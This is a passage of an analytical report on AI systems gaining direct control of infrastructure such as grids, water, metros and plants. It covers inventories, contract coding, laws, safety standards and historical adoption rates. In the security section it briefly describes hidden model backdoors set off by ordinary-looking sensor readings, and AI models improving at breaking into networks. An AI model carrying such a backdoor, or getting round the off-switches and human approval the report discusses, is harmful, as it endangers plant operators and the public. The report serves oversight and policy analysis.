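The inventory also has incomplete information on safeguards. AI Analytics found that agencies had a fail-safe in place for 37 of the 445 high-impact uses, were working on one for 81, judged it not applicable for 10 and gave no answer for 317. Some of the missing answers may be legitimate, because OMB requires an answer only for fully deployed uses.

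A small change to OMB's inventory form would help more than further reading of the entries. OMB could add "active controls" to its list of topics, with a box for whether a person approves each action. The Energy Department's cybersecurity office has already sorted AI in the energy sector into ten categories, and ExecutiveGov reports that "active controls" is one of them, separate from forecasting and predictive maintenance.

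### Thirteen agencies out of a hundred

New York State's list of its own AI uses, which is separate from the utility order, may omit many uses because the state asked a narrow question. It asked only about AI that "directly impacts the public", let each agency interpret the phrase, and excluded internal tools. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of about 100 state agencies reported a qualifying use, for a total of 19 programs. Nobody checked the answers independently.

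Zou found several omissions by comparing the list with other public records. The list leaves out the facial recognition system that the motor vehicles department has used to detect fraud since 2010. State contract records show that both the State Police and the homeland security department use Dataminr, but only homeland security reported it. Some agencies may have asked the state to withhold an entry for security reasons, and the state hasn't disclosed how many did.

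The most important gap for physical control may be the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York City's subway. In June 2026 the state narrowed its reporting requirement from "state entities" to "state agencies", and it hasn't clarified whether the MTA still has to report. A learned system could in principle start setting subway signals without appearing in the state's inventory.

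California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way last year, despite public controversies over several programs. A report of zero is therefore weak evidence when the agency decides for itself what counts. The utility order avoids part of this problem by asking for all uses, whether or not they affect the public. It still relies on each company to recognise its own AI, which some of the utility staff NERC interviewed couldn't do.

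### Coding contracts by what the software may do

The Dataminr case suggests a second way to find learned systems, by looking at what public bodies buy. EU countries advertise larger public contracts on the website TED (Tenders Electronic Daily), US federal agencies use SAM.gov, and China's State Grid publishes notices on its own bidding platform. A notice often comes with a technical specification, which is more informative than most press releases because an engineer who wants a working system has to write down what the software will connect to.

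It is probably better to search for the equipment first, and then check the results for signs that a system is learned and has direct control. A search for "AI" finds thousands of chatbots and misses a pump controller that the buyer calls "adaptive".

| Step | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | SCADA, pump control, signal control, dispatch | Leittechnik, Pumpensteuerung | 调度 (dispatch), 泵站 (pumping station) |
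| Learning | trained on historical data, neural network, reinforcement learning | selbstlernend, neuronales Netz | 强化学习 (reinforcement learning), 神经网络 (neural network) |
| Authority | closed loop, write access, operator approval | Regelung, Schreibzugriff | 闭环控制 (closed-loop control), 辅助决策 (decision support) |

TED also gives each notice a numerical product code, such as 42961200 for SCADA systems. These codes are the same in every language.

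The next step is to code each contract by the most it lets the software do: display information, recommend an action, write setpoints or operate equipment. The verbs and connections in the specification indicate which code applies. "Forecast inflow" is display, "propose a pump schedule" is recommend, and "transmit the schedule to the pump controllers" is setpoint writing, unless an operator has to confirm it first. A read-only connection rules out writing setpoints and operating equipment. If control is only an option the buyer may take up later, it belongs in a separate column with its date.

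A seller's denial of direct control shouldn't settle how a system is coded. Emerald AI makes software that turns a utility's request for less demand into targets for a data centre. Its head of product told Utility Dive that the platform "does not directly control utility or data center operations". But the platform coordinates actions involving cooling, batteries and backup generators, within limits that both sides agree beforehand. If a target reaches those machines without anyone approving it, the system should be coded as setpoint writing.

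Two people should code every notice separately, because the interesting codes are rare. Suppose each of them codes 100 notices and puts 80 under display, 12 under recommend, 5 under setpoint writing and 3 under operating equipment. They agree on 88. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who assigned codes at random in those proportions would agree 66 percent of the time, mostly on "display", so κ is (0.88 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.65. That is decent for many purposes, but the 12 disagreements outnumber the 8 notices that each person coded as "control", so the count of control contracts could easily be off by half. A third person should read every notice that either of them put in the last two codes.

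### Three real purchases

In 2025 the Interior Department signed a $680,000 contract with Upstream Tech for AI river forecasts. Yachnin (2025), in *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts*, describes a pilot project on Western reservoirs. The software only predicts how much water will arrive, so its code is "display". Upstream Tech's own account, *Reclamation and HydroForecast* (2025), describes "deploying" the technology across important river basins, dams and reservoirs, which could be misread to mean that AI runs the dams. The code would change to "setpoint writing" if a later contract connected the forecast to the controllers that release the water.

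The second purchase is harder to classify. The FAA is working with three companies on software called Strategic Management of Airspace Routing Trajectories (SMART). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy at first declined to name the companies (Quartz, 2026). Futurism later relayed a Bloomberg report that they were Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence. The software's name suggests that it routes aircraft, but Palantir described its contract as being for "a data analytics tool", and a participant told Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026), in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, that the effort isn't focused on "safety critical functions".

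Palantir's contract should be coded as "display" for now. The other two should stay uncoded until somebody reads their specifications, because a tool that suggests new routes to controllers would count as "recommend". Coding the contracts from their names alone would rate all three too high.

The third purchase, the Energy Department's Dataminr tool, is also coded as display. Neither this tool nor the river forecasts give a learned system any authority over equipment, although the buyers run dams and nuclear weapons sites. The SMART contracts can't be settled until somebody reads the two uncoded specifications. Three purchases that made the news can't establish what share of purchases grant such authority, but they show that the method can distinguish what a contract provides from what its name or publicity suggests.

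The dispatch agent in Xinchang halted hydropower units in June 2026, but it is unclear whether a dispatcher approved the commands. If State Grid bought the software through a tender, the specification probably states whether a dispatcher must confirm each command.

### When the label changes

The NRC is one of the agencies replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" after September's executive order, and the change is uneven. The NRC warns that some of its pages will still use the old term during the transition.

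The Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), last updated on 22 October, uses the new term in its title and description but still includes "artificial intelligence" in its search tags. The data cover October and November 2025, almost a year before the order, so a reader who trusted the title could conclude that the department was using superintelligent software then.

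Suppose the number of relevant notices rises from 100 to 120 in a year, and 30 percent of the 120 use only the new term. A search for the old term would find 84, an apparent fall of 16 percent. Adding "super intelligence" to the search fixes this, but adding the abbreviation "SI" would be a mistake, because in French notices it usually means an information system and would bring in many unrelated computer contracts. Searching by equipment first avoids most of these problems, since no executive order has changed the names of equipment such as pumps.

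Changes in official categories cause similar problems. Until 2025, federal agencies labelled risky uses as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", and about 16 percent of entries had one of these labels. OMB then merged the two into "high-impact" and changed the criteria, and the share fell to 12 percent. The old safety label made it much easier to find systems that control equipment, because it separated dams and trains from benefit claims. A simple text search for "high-impact" also returns 555 entries instead of 445, because the label for uses that agencies ruled out as high-impact contains the same words.

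### What contracts leave out

Most of the best-documented learned controllers would never appear in a tender database. ENEOS Materials and Google are private companies and don't have to advertise what they buy. Swissgrid's autopilot grew out of master's theses, so the early work may not have involved a contract. SAM.gov covers only federal purchases, so it omits nearly all American waterworks and traffic departments, which are run by cities and counties. Tenders are therefore most useful for public water, rail and grid companies in Europe and China, and nearly useless for refineries.

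A city may also buy software that can write setpoints and run it for years only as a display. The contract date gives the earliest time that control could have started. Tenders might therefore be useful as an early sign, but only a log or an engineer can confirm that control did start. A software update that turns an older controller into a learned one may not need a new purchase, in which case the public record would show only a routine renewal of the maintenance contract.

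Counting contracts can also be a very poor measure of scale. Suppose nine water companies each buy a forecast display for one pumping station, and a tenth buys software that writes setpoints at 40 stations. Setpoint writing then accounts for 10 percent of the contracts but 82 percent of the stations. The specification usually gives the number of sites, and anyone coding the notice should record it. They should also phone the buyer a year later, because the software may have been installed at only three of the 40 stations.

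## Laws, standards and security rules

Rules can determine whether and when an owner may let a learned system control equipment directly. None of the main American and European rules forbids this outright, but some attach conditions to it, and New York's reporting order only requires a record of it. Most of the conditions apply to systems that protect people from accidents, so a learned system that only saves steam or electricity often faces no special rule.

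### Montana's off switch

In April 2025 Montana passed an act that limited the state's power to restrict computing and created one duty for infrastructure under AI control. A marked-up version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) shows that this duty was broader in the original bill. The bill required the deployer to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

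Lawmakers deleted both requirements. The text in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the deployer develops after deploying the system. A power company could therefore give a learned system control of its breakers before it starts writing the policy. The deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, when developing the policy, and a plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The act sets no deadline and doesn't require the policy to be filed with the state.

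The duty covers 22 kinds of facility, including power plants and water systems, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). It applies only if the AI makes a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define, or is a substantial factor in one. The act also exempts narrow procedural tasks, and an owner could argue that moving a cooling valve every five minutes is one.

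Any state or local restriction on lawful computing in Montana must now serve a compelling government interest, a test courts apply very strictly. The bill originally listed the ability to shut down an AI system and return a facility to human control as one such interest, but the Montana Legislature's final text lists only the risk management policy. This change may matter more in the long run. The list isn't exhaustive, so a later shutdown rule might still survive in court, but the agency that wrote it would have a harder case.

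Some descriptions of Montana's law still include text that was deleted before enactment. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, for example, lists a shutdown mechanism and an annual review among the law's requirements. Judging a law's strictness therefore requires reading the enacted version.

No other state seems to have enacted the same duty by mid-2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which a House committee has approved, would be slightly stricter. It would require the operator to adopt a risk management policy that conforms to a recognised framework, either before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) also proposed risk management policies. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for such laws, list a similar bill in South Carolina.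 New Hampshire's version did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026).

### California's approval rule

California started from the opposite position to Montana but ended up fairly close to it. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces the versions of a state senate bill on AI in critical infrastructure. The first declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans there. A later version dropped the ban and required a person at each state agency to monitor the AI in real time and approve every action before it was carried out. It exempted only existing systems that would be destabilised by pausing for approval.

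The July 2025 version went further by letting an agency review the system's actions periodically if its own staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive". That exception would cover many of the cases where owners most want to give a learned system direct control. Swissgrid's operators hardly used their advisory tool because it took too much of their time, and a Californian agency in the same position could probably have claimed the exception. The bill stalled in committee on 13 August 2026.

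The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis of the bill, reports that industry groups objected mainly to a proposed incident-reporting system, which the bill's author agreed to remove. Owners would have had to report any AI failure that required manual intervention to prevent harm or restore service, and the state could have published those reports. Removing the system was the bigger loss for anyone trying to measure learned control, because the evidence so far includes no public record of such interventions.

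### The European Union's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must directly protect the infrastructure from events that would injure people or damage property to count as a safety component. Systems that only inform people or improve efficiency do not qualify.

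Whether a person approves each action makes no difference to this test. The draft explains that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't escape the class just by adding an approval button. As a result, the EU's line runs across the line between advice and control:

| Learned system | Moves equipment | High-risk under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Yes |
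| Analyses traffic and only informs | No | No |
| Detects anomalies in grid stability | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | No |
| Cuts steam use at a gas plant with separate interlocks | Yes | Probably not |

The electricity examples come from McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. The last row is an inference. Gas treatment is a covered activity, but the draft excludes systems meant to save energy, which is the purpose of a controller like the one at Fadhili. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Keeping the old interlocks therefore gives an owner a better argument for staying out of the class, and it also makes the plant safer.

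The backup test fits badly with the traffic-light example. The draft counts the timing software as a safety component even though roadside cabinets already contain a monitor that stops conflicting green signals. The final guidelines may resolve this. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised them by the end of 2026.

The high-risk class is also limited to operators that their own government has designated as critical entities, so the same pump controller could be high-risk at a large city's waterworks and unregulated in the next town. Chemical plants aren't a listed sector, so a column like Yokkaichi's in Europe would fall outside this part of the Act.

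Systems in this class may still run in closed loop. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation but requires a design that lets people oversee the system. Where relevant, the requirement includes limits the system can't override, responsiveness to the operator, and supervisors with the training and authority to step in. Under Article 14, those supervisors should also know about automation bias. This is sensible, but the flight and hospital experiments give little reason to think that knowing about the bias is enough to prevent it.

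None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act a few days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. Machinery has separate requirements, due by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

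The delay gives owners an incentive to put high-risk systems into use before December 2027. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use before then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A project as slow as Yokkaichi, which took 17 months to reach closed loop, would have had to start by July 2026 to meet the deadline. Projects already in advisory mode could easily meet it. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a significant change in design. If it does, owners would have a reason to keep running an old model after a better one is ready.

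### Reactors and the North American grid

Older rules can slow the adoption of learned control even if they don't mention it. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's framework did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. A learned system at a reactor still has to meet the rules for digital instrumentation and control, which get stricter as the system's role in safety grows. When the report was published, nuclear plants used AI only for work unrelated to safety.

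The NRC published a review of the gaps in its rules in October 2024. According to its list of achievements, it held a public workshop on the results in September 2025. The list, last updated in November 2025, includes no new rule for learned control, and developing the framework further was still a task for 2026. Another workshop on AI in the nuclear sector followed in September 2026.

Muhlheim and colleagues favour filling gaps with guidance rather than new regulations. Guidance should be quicker, but until it exists, the first company to propose a learned controller for a safety function has to argue its case under rules written for other equipment. US rules have also long reserved a reactor's controls for licensed operators, and a neural network can't hold a licence. Few companies will want to go first, particularly when they have so little to gain.

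NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the security standards for computers that monitor or control North America's high-voltage grid. Tom Alrich, who writes a blog on the standards, explains in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid* that most of these, too, contain nothing for or against generative AI, which they predate. Some people in the field want to extend them so that an AI agent could get the same kind of access as a trained and vetted employee.

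Alrich argues that an AI agent should never control the power grid, because the grid needs "100% certainty". In his view, nobody can audit a large language model well enough to know that it will never invent an emergency and disconnect a line, and when it does make a mistake, its supplier can't be sure of fixing the cause.

That standard is too high, because nothing on the grid meets it. Protective relays sometimes open breakers when they shouldn't, and grid operators keep spare capacity partly for that reason. Alrich's argument is also about language models and is much weaker for a small trained controller whose only output is a number between two limits. But he makes a good point about fixes. An engineer who finds a faulty relay setting can correct it and know the fault is gone, while retraining a model may remove one mistake and introduce another.

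Alrich does not object to models that only advise an authorised person. The CIP requirements apply to systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes, and in his reading these models cannot. North American utilities therefore have a practical reason to stop at advisory mode, since removing the approval step would bring the software under the full set of security rules. The exemption depends on the person really deciding, because if an operator approves a bad switching recommendation unread after ten seconds, the model has affected the grid well within 15 minutes.

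### Why a trained network is hard to certify

Industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508 require engineers to show that each safety function meets its specification. This is manageable for a fixed rule such as "close the feed valve above 12 bar". An engineer can point to the line of code, test it just below and just above 12 bar, and check what happens when the sensor fails.

A trained network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of fitted numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Engineers can't test every case either. If a network reads 15 sensors and each reading is rounded to one of 20 levels, there are 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a million years. Mathematical methods can prove limits on the output of some small networks, but someone still has to write down every limit that matters. Each retraining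 also produces a new network, and the old evidence may not apply to it.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little guidance on putting learned systems in direct control. It lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at three of its four safety levels. An engineer may still do so, but has to justify it.

Two ISO documents from 2024 take a more practical approach, according to Sharma and Pursiainen. ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses AI in safety-related functions and includes the option of placing conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. A plant that does this certifies the interlock and treats the AI as an ordinary controller that may be wrong. The owners at Yokkaichi and Fadhili built their systems this way. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system, take back control of it and verify that they can.

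Safety standards delay the use of learned systems for protection far more than for routine control. A refinery could let a neural network choose its setpoints years before anyone certified one to replace the emergency shutdown system.

| Learned system | What the rule does to direct control | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Controller at a Montana power plant | Records it, in a policy the owner keeps | Since April 2025 |
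| The same in Ohio | Would record it, sometimes before deployment | Bill approved by a House committee |
| Controller at a Californian state agency | Would have required approval or periodic review | Stalled in August 2026 |
| Safety component at a designated EU utility | Attaches conditions on oversight and design | From 2 December 2027 |
| Efficiency controller at the same utility | Probably nothing under the high-risk rules | Draft guidelines, May 2026 |
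| Controller at a US reactor | Attaches conditions that depend on its safety role | Now, under older rules |
| System that can switch a major US power line | Attaches security conditions that don't mention AI | Now, under older rules |
| Controller in a process plant | Leaves it possible if separate protection meets the standard | Now |

### Keeping learned systems off the control network

Security agencies have mostly relied on advice. The joint guidance from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies is voluntary. The agencies ask owners to keep people responsible for safety and to have a fallback for when the AI fails. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a standing connection back in.

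Such a one-way connection is enough for forecasting. The oil cooler's temperatures can flow out to a model, and the model's prediction can appear on a screen. Writing a setpoint requires a path in the other direction, which an attacker could also use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in its tests, AI models were getting better at breaking into computer networks without human help. If such attacks become cheap to carry out, a plant with no inbound connection is much safer than one with a well-defended connection.

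Attackers can also target the model. Sharma and Pursiainen describe hidden backdoors, which leave a model working normally until a particular input triggers them. A plant could install such a model on an isolated network and never notice the backdoor. Isolation helps here too, but less, because the trigger might be an ordinary-looking sensor reading.

The argument against isolation is that it also blocks most of the benefit. If recommendations can enter the control system only through an operator's keyboard, operators have to type in valve positions every 15 minutes, as they did at ENEOS Materials for six months. Typing isn't a reliable defence either, since a tired operator will enter a malicious recommendation as readily as a good one.

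Much of this disagreement goes away if the learned system runs inside the plant. A small trained controller, like the kind in use at Yokkaichi, needs no internet connection once it is installed. Strict isolation would therefore restrict it much less than a large language model that runs in a supplier's data centre and needs that connection.

A plant that needs an outside connection can limit it to a single number. A simple gateway could accept a temperature between 42 and 48 degrees every five minutes and discard everything else. An attacker who took over the model could then waste energy but couldn't reach the reactor controls, provided the gateway had no flaws. Security rules that specified such a gateway would slow learned control less than a ban on connections, and would probably protect plants better than a general request to manage risk.

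### Bounded autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen propose bounded autonomy, in which a learned system acts alone only within limits that people set, and the amount of human involvement depends on the task. They argue that learned systems can handle the normal variation in their training data but not a crisis, in which failures spread between networks in ways that nobody modelled.

They describe four ways to divide control between the system and people. For balancing within milliseconds, the system acts alone. In steady operation, it acts while a person supervises and can take over. To restore service after a failure, it proposes actions that a person must approve. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits, and the system works only within them. One installation may switch between these arrangements or use several at once.

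This paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, but its scheme fits the known cases fairly well. Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Swissgrid's autopilot are all examples of steady operation under supervision. The fastest category is less useful for forecasting because fixed automation already covers most of it.

The handover is difficult because a system that normally runs the plant but returns control to people in an emergency does so at the worst moment, when they have had little recent practice. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis, and they recommend simulation training and exercises. A rule based on their scheme would need to make those exercises compulsory, because people who have never taken over can make little use of the right to do so.

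### Delay now or dependence later

People who want light rules point to the cost of waiting. If a distillation column uses €1 million of steam a year, each year of delay in achieving a 40 percent saving costs €400,000, plus the emissions. Barkley and Chinault also object in principle to requiring permission. They think the state should punish harmful conduct rather than restrict tools, because it can't foresee which uses will be valuable. Even so, they accept risk management and human override requirements for AI in critical infrastructure, so the off-switch requirement that Montana deleted would have been compatible with their position.

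The case for strict rules rests on how hard it is to take back control once a learned system has it. Suppose ten operators know how to run the column by hand, and two leave every year. If the learned system runs all the time, their replacements never get the practice, and after five years nobody with that experience is left. By then, following an order to switch the system off could be more dangerous than leaving it on, even though the company never decided to make the change permanent.

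The evidence for both arguments is weak. The reported savings come from a handful of sites, mostly through vendors, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly operators lose their skills at a plant under learned control. An overly strict rule wastes money until lawmakers relax it, but they may be unable to tighten a loose one until the plant has trained a new crew.

Requiring crews to practise manual control would address the second problem without making the first much worse. If the crew ran the column by hand for two days in every thirty, the average saving would fall from 40 percent to about 37 percent. Montana's original bill came close to this by requiring a plan for operating without the AI, reviewed and tested every year. That requirement was probably the most valuable part of what lawmakers deleted, and it wouldn't have delayed any deployment by much.

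### When regulators took control back

No publicly documented incident seems to have led an operator or regulator to take control of a valve, breaker or signal away from a learned system. That could mean such incidents are rare, but there are also few such systems, and owners have little reason to publish their failures. Google may have returned its data centres to advisory mode, but it hasn't linked any such change to an accident.

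The closest cases involve cars. Energy Central's list of AI failures includes the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The state's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later.

In both cases the state acted within weeks, because it knew which company was responsible and could order it off the road. A city can also do without robotaxis at short notice. Montana, by contrast, has no list of learned controllers at power plants and no permit to suspend, and a plant may need its controller to keep running.

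## How fast earlier automation was given control

Learned controllers are too new to show how long an industry takes to adopt them. Older automation has records going back decades, which a forecaster can use as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to base a forecast on. Advanced process control (APC), driverless metros, adaptive traffic signals and automatic control of power grids all took over decisions that people used to make, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote.

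### Refineries

Most APC is model predictive control (MPC), which plans a series of moves, makes only the first, and plans again with new measurements. In *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) date the first use of Shell Oil's version to 1973. A method from the early 1960s had spread quickly in aerospace but hardly at all in process plants. It generally ignored limits on valves and temperatures, but Qin and Badgwell think the main obstacle may have been cultural, because plant engineers either didn't know the theory or considered it impractical.

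Engineers normally give MPC control of a plant as part of installing it. They test the plant, fit a model to the results and try the controller in simulation. They then connect it in open-loop mode to check its predictions before closing the loop. The survey mentions no long period in which operators typed in the controller's advice, as they did at Yokkaichi.

Badgwell and Qin (2002) report in *Industrial Model Predictive Control* that their surveys found 2,200 applications of the technology in late 1995 and 4,600 through 1999. The total grew about 20 percent a year, but the second survey also covered more vendors. Companies from the first survey, including those that had since merged, accounted for only about 3,980 of the later total. Counting only those companies, growth was 16 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 years instead of 3.8.

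Two-thirds of the applications that vendors classified were in refining. That was an average of nearly three for each of the world's roughly 700 refineries, although large sites probably had many and small ones none. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) calls MPC "commonplace" in refining and petrochemicals. MPC therefore took 25 to 30 years to go from first use to common use in the industry where it paid best. An undated presentation from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, mentions "tens of thousands" of installations, but that figure is too vague to use for extending the growth rate.

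A few of these controllers were already learned systems, or close to it. Two products in the survey, Pavilion's Process Perfecter and Aspen Target, used neural networks in their plant models, and vendors had reported 49 applications by 1999, about 1 percent of the total. Aspen Target switched off its neural network when the plant moved outside the conditions in its training data. Learned models were therefore used in closed-loop control more than twenty years before Yokkaichi, whose claim to be first concerns reinforcement learning.

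### Driverless metros

Metros have the best year-by-year record of automation. RATP (2016), which runs the Paris metro, traces its automation work back to the 1950s. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 at grade 2 on the railway automation scale, which means that trains drive themselves with an operator in the cab. The first line with no staff on board opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, according to Rail UK (2018). Trains had been driving themselves for more than a decade before any line ran without staff on board, and in 2016 about 90 percent of the Paris network was still at grade 2.

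The figures below come from *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international association of public transport. In these figures, only grade 4 lines count as driverless.

| Year | Driverless lines (km) | All metro lines (km) | Driverless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 205 | Not given | Not given |
| 2010 | 497 | 9,512 | 5.2% |
| 2013 | 662 | 10,922 | 6.1% |
| 2020 | 1,277 | 17,292 | 7.4% |
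| 2023 | 2,279 | 20,453 | 11.1% |

If a quantity grows from N₁ to N₂ in t years at a steady rate, then

yearly growth = (N₂/N₁)^(1/t) − 1 and doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

The driverless network grew by a factor of 3.44 (2,279/662) from 2013 to 2023. This is 13.2 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of 10 × ln 2 / ln 3.44, or 5.6 years. Starting from 2000 instead gives 11 percent a year and a doubling time of 6.6 years.

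But the total length of the world's metros also nearly doubled between 2013 and 2023, so the driverless share grew much more slowly than the driverless length, with a doubling time of 11.4 years by the same formula. The share is the better measure of how willing cities are to hand over control, because a country that builds a lot of metro will add driverless kilometres even if its preferences don't change.

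Those preferences seem to have changed recently. Between 2013 and 2020, cities added 6,370 km of metro line. The driverless part of the network grew by only 615 km, including any old lines that cities converted, so at most 10 percent of the new construction was driverless. Between 2020 and 2023, that upper limit rose to 32 percent. A forecast made in 2020 from the driverless share of all existing lines would have missed this change, because lines built decades earlier make up most of the total.

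Forecasts based on planned projects were also wrong. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km of automated metro at the end of 2018 and projected three times as much by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to plan. Only about 60 percent of that increase opened on time. An earlier forecast, reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, was too low, and the network passed that length two years early. Learned controllers will probably be harder to forecast than metro lines, which take years to build in public view.

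Rolling Stock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found only 1,686 km of driverless metro lines in 2023. The larger count includes some monorails and people movers, which may explain the difference. Switching from one count to the other would add or erase more than two years of growth.

### Traffic signals

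Adaptive traffic signals adjust their timing to current traffic instead of following a fixed plan. The best-known systems, SCATS from Sydney and SCOOT from Britain, date from the 1970s. Both have always adjusted timings without a person approving each change, because no city could afford the staff that would require.

Half a century later, adaptive traffic signals are still uncommon in the United States. The 2004 survey *Arterial Management* counted 5,576 signals under real-time adaptive control out of about 152,000, or 3.7 percent. An undated Federal Highway Administration page puts the share below 1 percent. The two figures may cover different signals, or agencies answering the survey may have interpreted "adaptive" broadly.

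The latest survey, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Deployment Tracking Survey* (2025), asked agencies a different question. In its 2023 data, 79 of 221 state highway districts (36 percent) and 46 of 217 local agencies (21 percent) had some adaptive signals, but most of those agencies used them at fewer than a quarter of their intersections. If every agency were the same size and at the middle of its reported range, adaptive control would cover about 8 or 9 percent of signals. This estimate is probably too high, because an agency that buys the technology for one busy road would be near the bottom of its range.

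The share slightly more than doubled in 19 years if these surveys are comparable, which is doubtful. FHWA had been promoting the technology for much of that time. *Adaptive Signal Control* (2018), a Transportation Research Board notice, describes more than twenty years of federal research and outreach. A lack of connections between signals and central computers doesn't seem to explain the slow pace either. *Arterial Management* (2008) reports that 54 percent of signals in major metropolitan areas were already under central computer control. Cities could send these signals new timings, but most had not bought software that would keep changing them.

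### Power grids

The record for power grids is less complete, and its dates are approximate. Automatic generation control raises and lowers the output of power stations to keep the grid's frequency steady and the flows between neighbouring grids on schedule. Operators once did this by watching meters and telephoning the stations. Automatic controllers began to replace them in the late 1920s and were normal on the large American grids by the 1950s. They now send new targets every few seconds, too often for operators to approve each one.

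Automatic frequency control on power grids went from first use to near-universal use in roughly 30 years, while adaptive traffic signals are still not near-universal after 50. One likely reason is that a single control centre can regulate the frequency for a whole region, so a few dozen decisions were enough to cover most of a country. Thousands of American cities and counties run traffic signals, and each has to pay for an adaptive system and find someone to maintain it. Joining grids together also made manual control harder, whereas a mediocre fixed timing plan still gets cars through a junction.

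Automatic fault isolation on local grids has spread one line at a time, more like traffic signals. Many American utilities installed it with federal stimulus money after 2009. Some first had an operator confirm each switching plan and later let the software act alone. This is the same sequence as at Yokkaichi, except that the utilities' software followed fixed rules. A yearly count comparable to UITP's is hard to find.

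| Technology | First working use | First use without approval of each action | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC in refineries | 1973 | 1973, as far as the record shows | After 25 to 30 years |
| Metros | Trials in the 1950s | 1960s with staff on board, 1981 without | Driverless lines were 11 percent of the network after 42 years |
| Adaptive signals, US | 1970s, in other countries | 1970s | Probably under a tenth of signals after about 50 years |
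| Automatic generation control, US | Late 1920s | Late 1920s | After about 30 years |
| Automatic fault isolation, US | Before 2009 | Varies by utility | Share unknown |

### Installed, then switched off

Most of these series count what owners installed, but operators often switch controllers off. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* (van der Bijl, 2023), a Yokogawa conference abstract, cites expert estimates that up to 30 percent of control loops run in manual and more than 65 percent underperform. *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020) traces nearly identical figures to a 1993 article by David Ender, the head of a control company. Yokogawa was therefore probably using a thirty-year-old observation to promote a new product.

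Nash's own data show better results. Among controllers at 116 plants, 14 percent were out of their intended mode most of the time, and another 5 percent occasionally were. However, Nash's company sells software that monitors controllers, and plants that pay for monitoring probably look after their controllers better than most. Results were worse in an older sample of 26,000 PID controllers. Around 2000, Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* reported that 36 percent of them were effectively in open loop. Some were meant to be in open loop, such as those that plants use only at start-up, and others were stuck at a limit.

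Desborough and Miller, who worked for the vendor Honeywell, report that as many as 30 percent of MPC controllers were inoperative. Operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that these controllers could hardly move anything. If both shares applied to the 4,600 applications of 1999, about 1,840 would have been doing useful work, fewer than vendors had installed by 1995.

Operators restrict or switch off these controllers for understandable reasons. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues describe a paper-machine controller that adjusts steam pressure in two dryer sections to keep two moisture readings on target. When one steam supply reaches its limit, the controller lets the first reading drift off target to bring the second closer. This move is correct, but it looks like a mistake to an operator used to separate PID loops. An operator who doesn't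 understand a move may switch the controller off for the rest of the shift.

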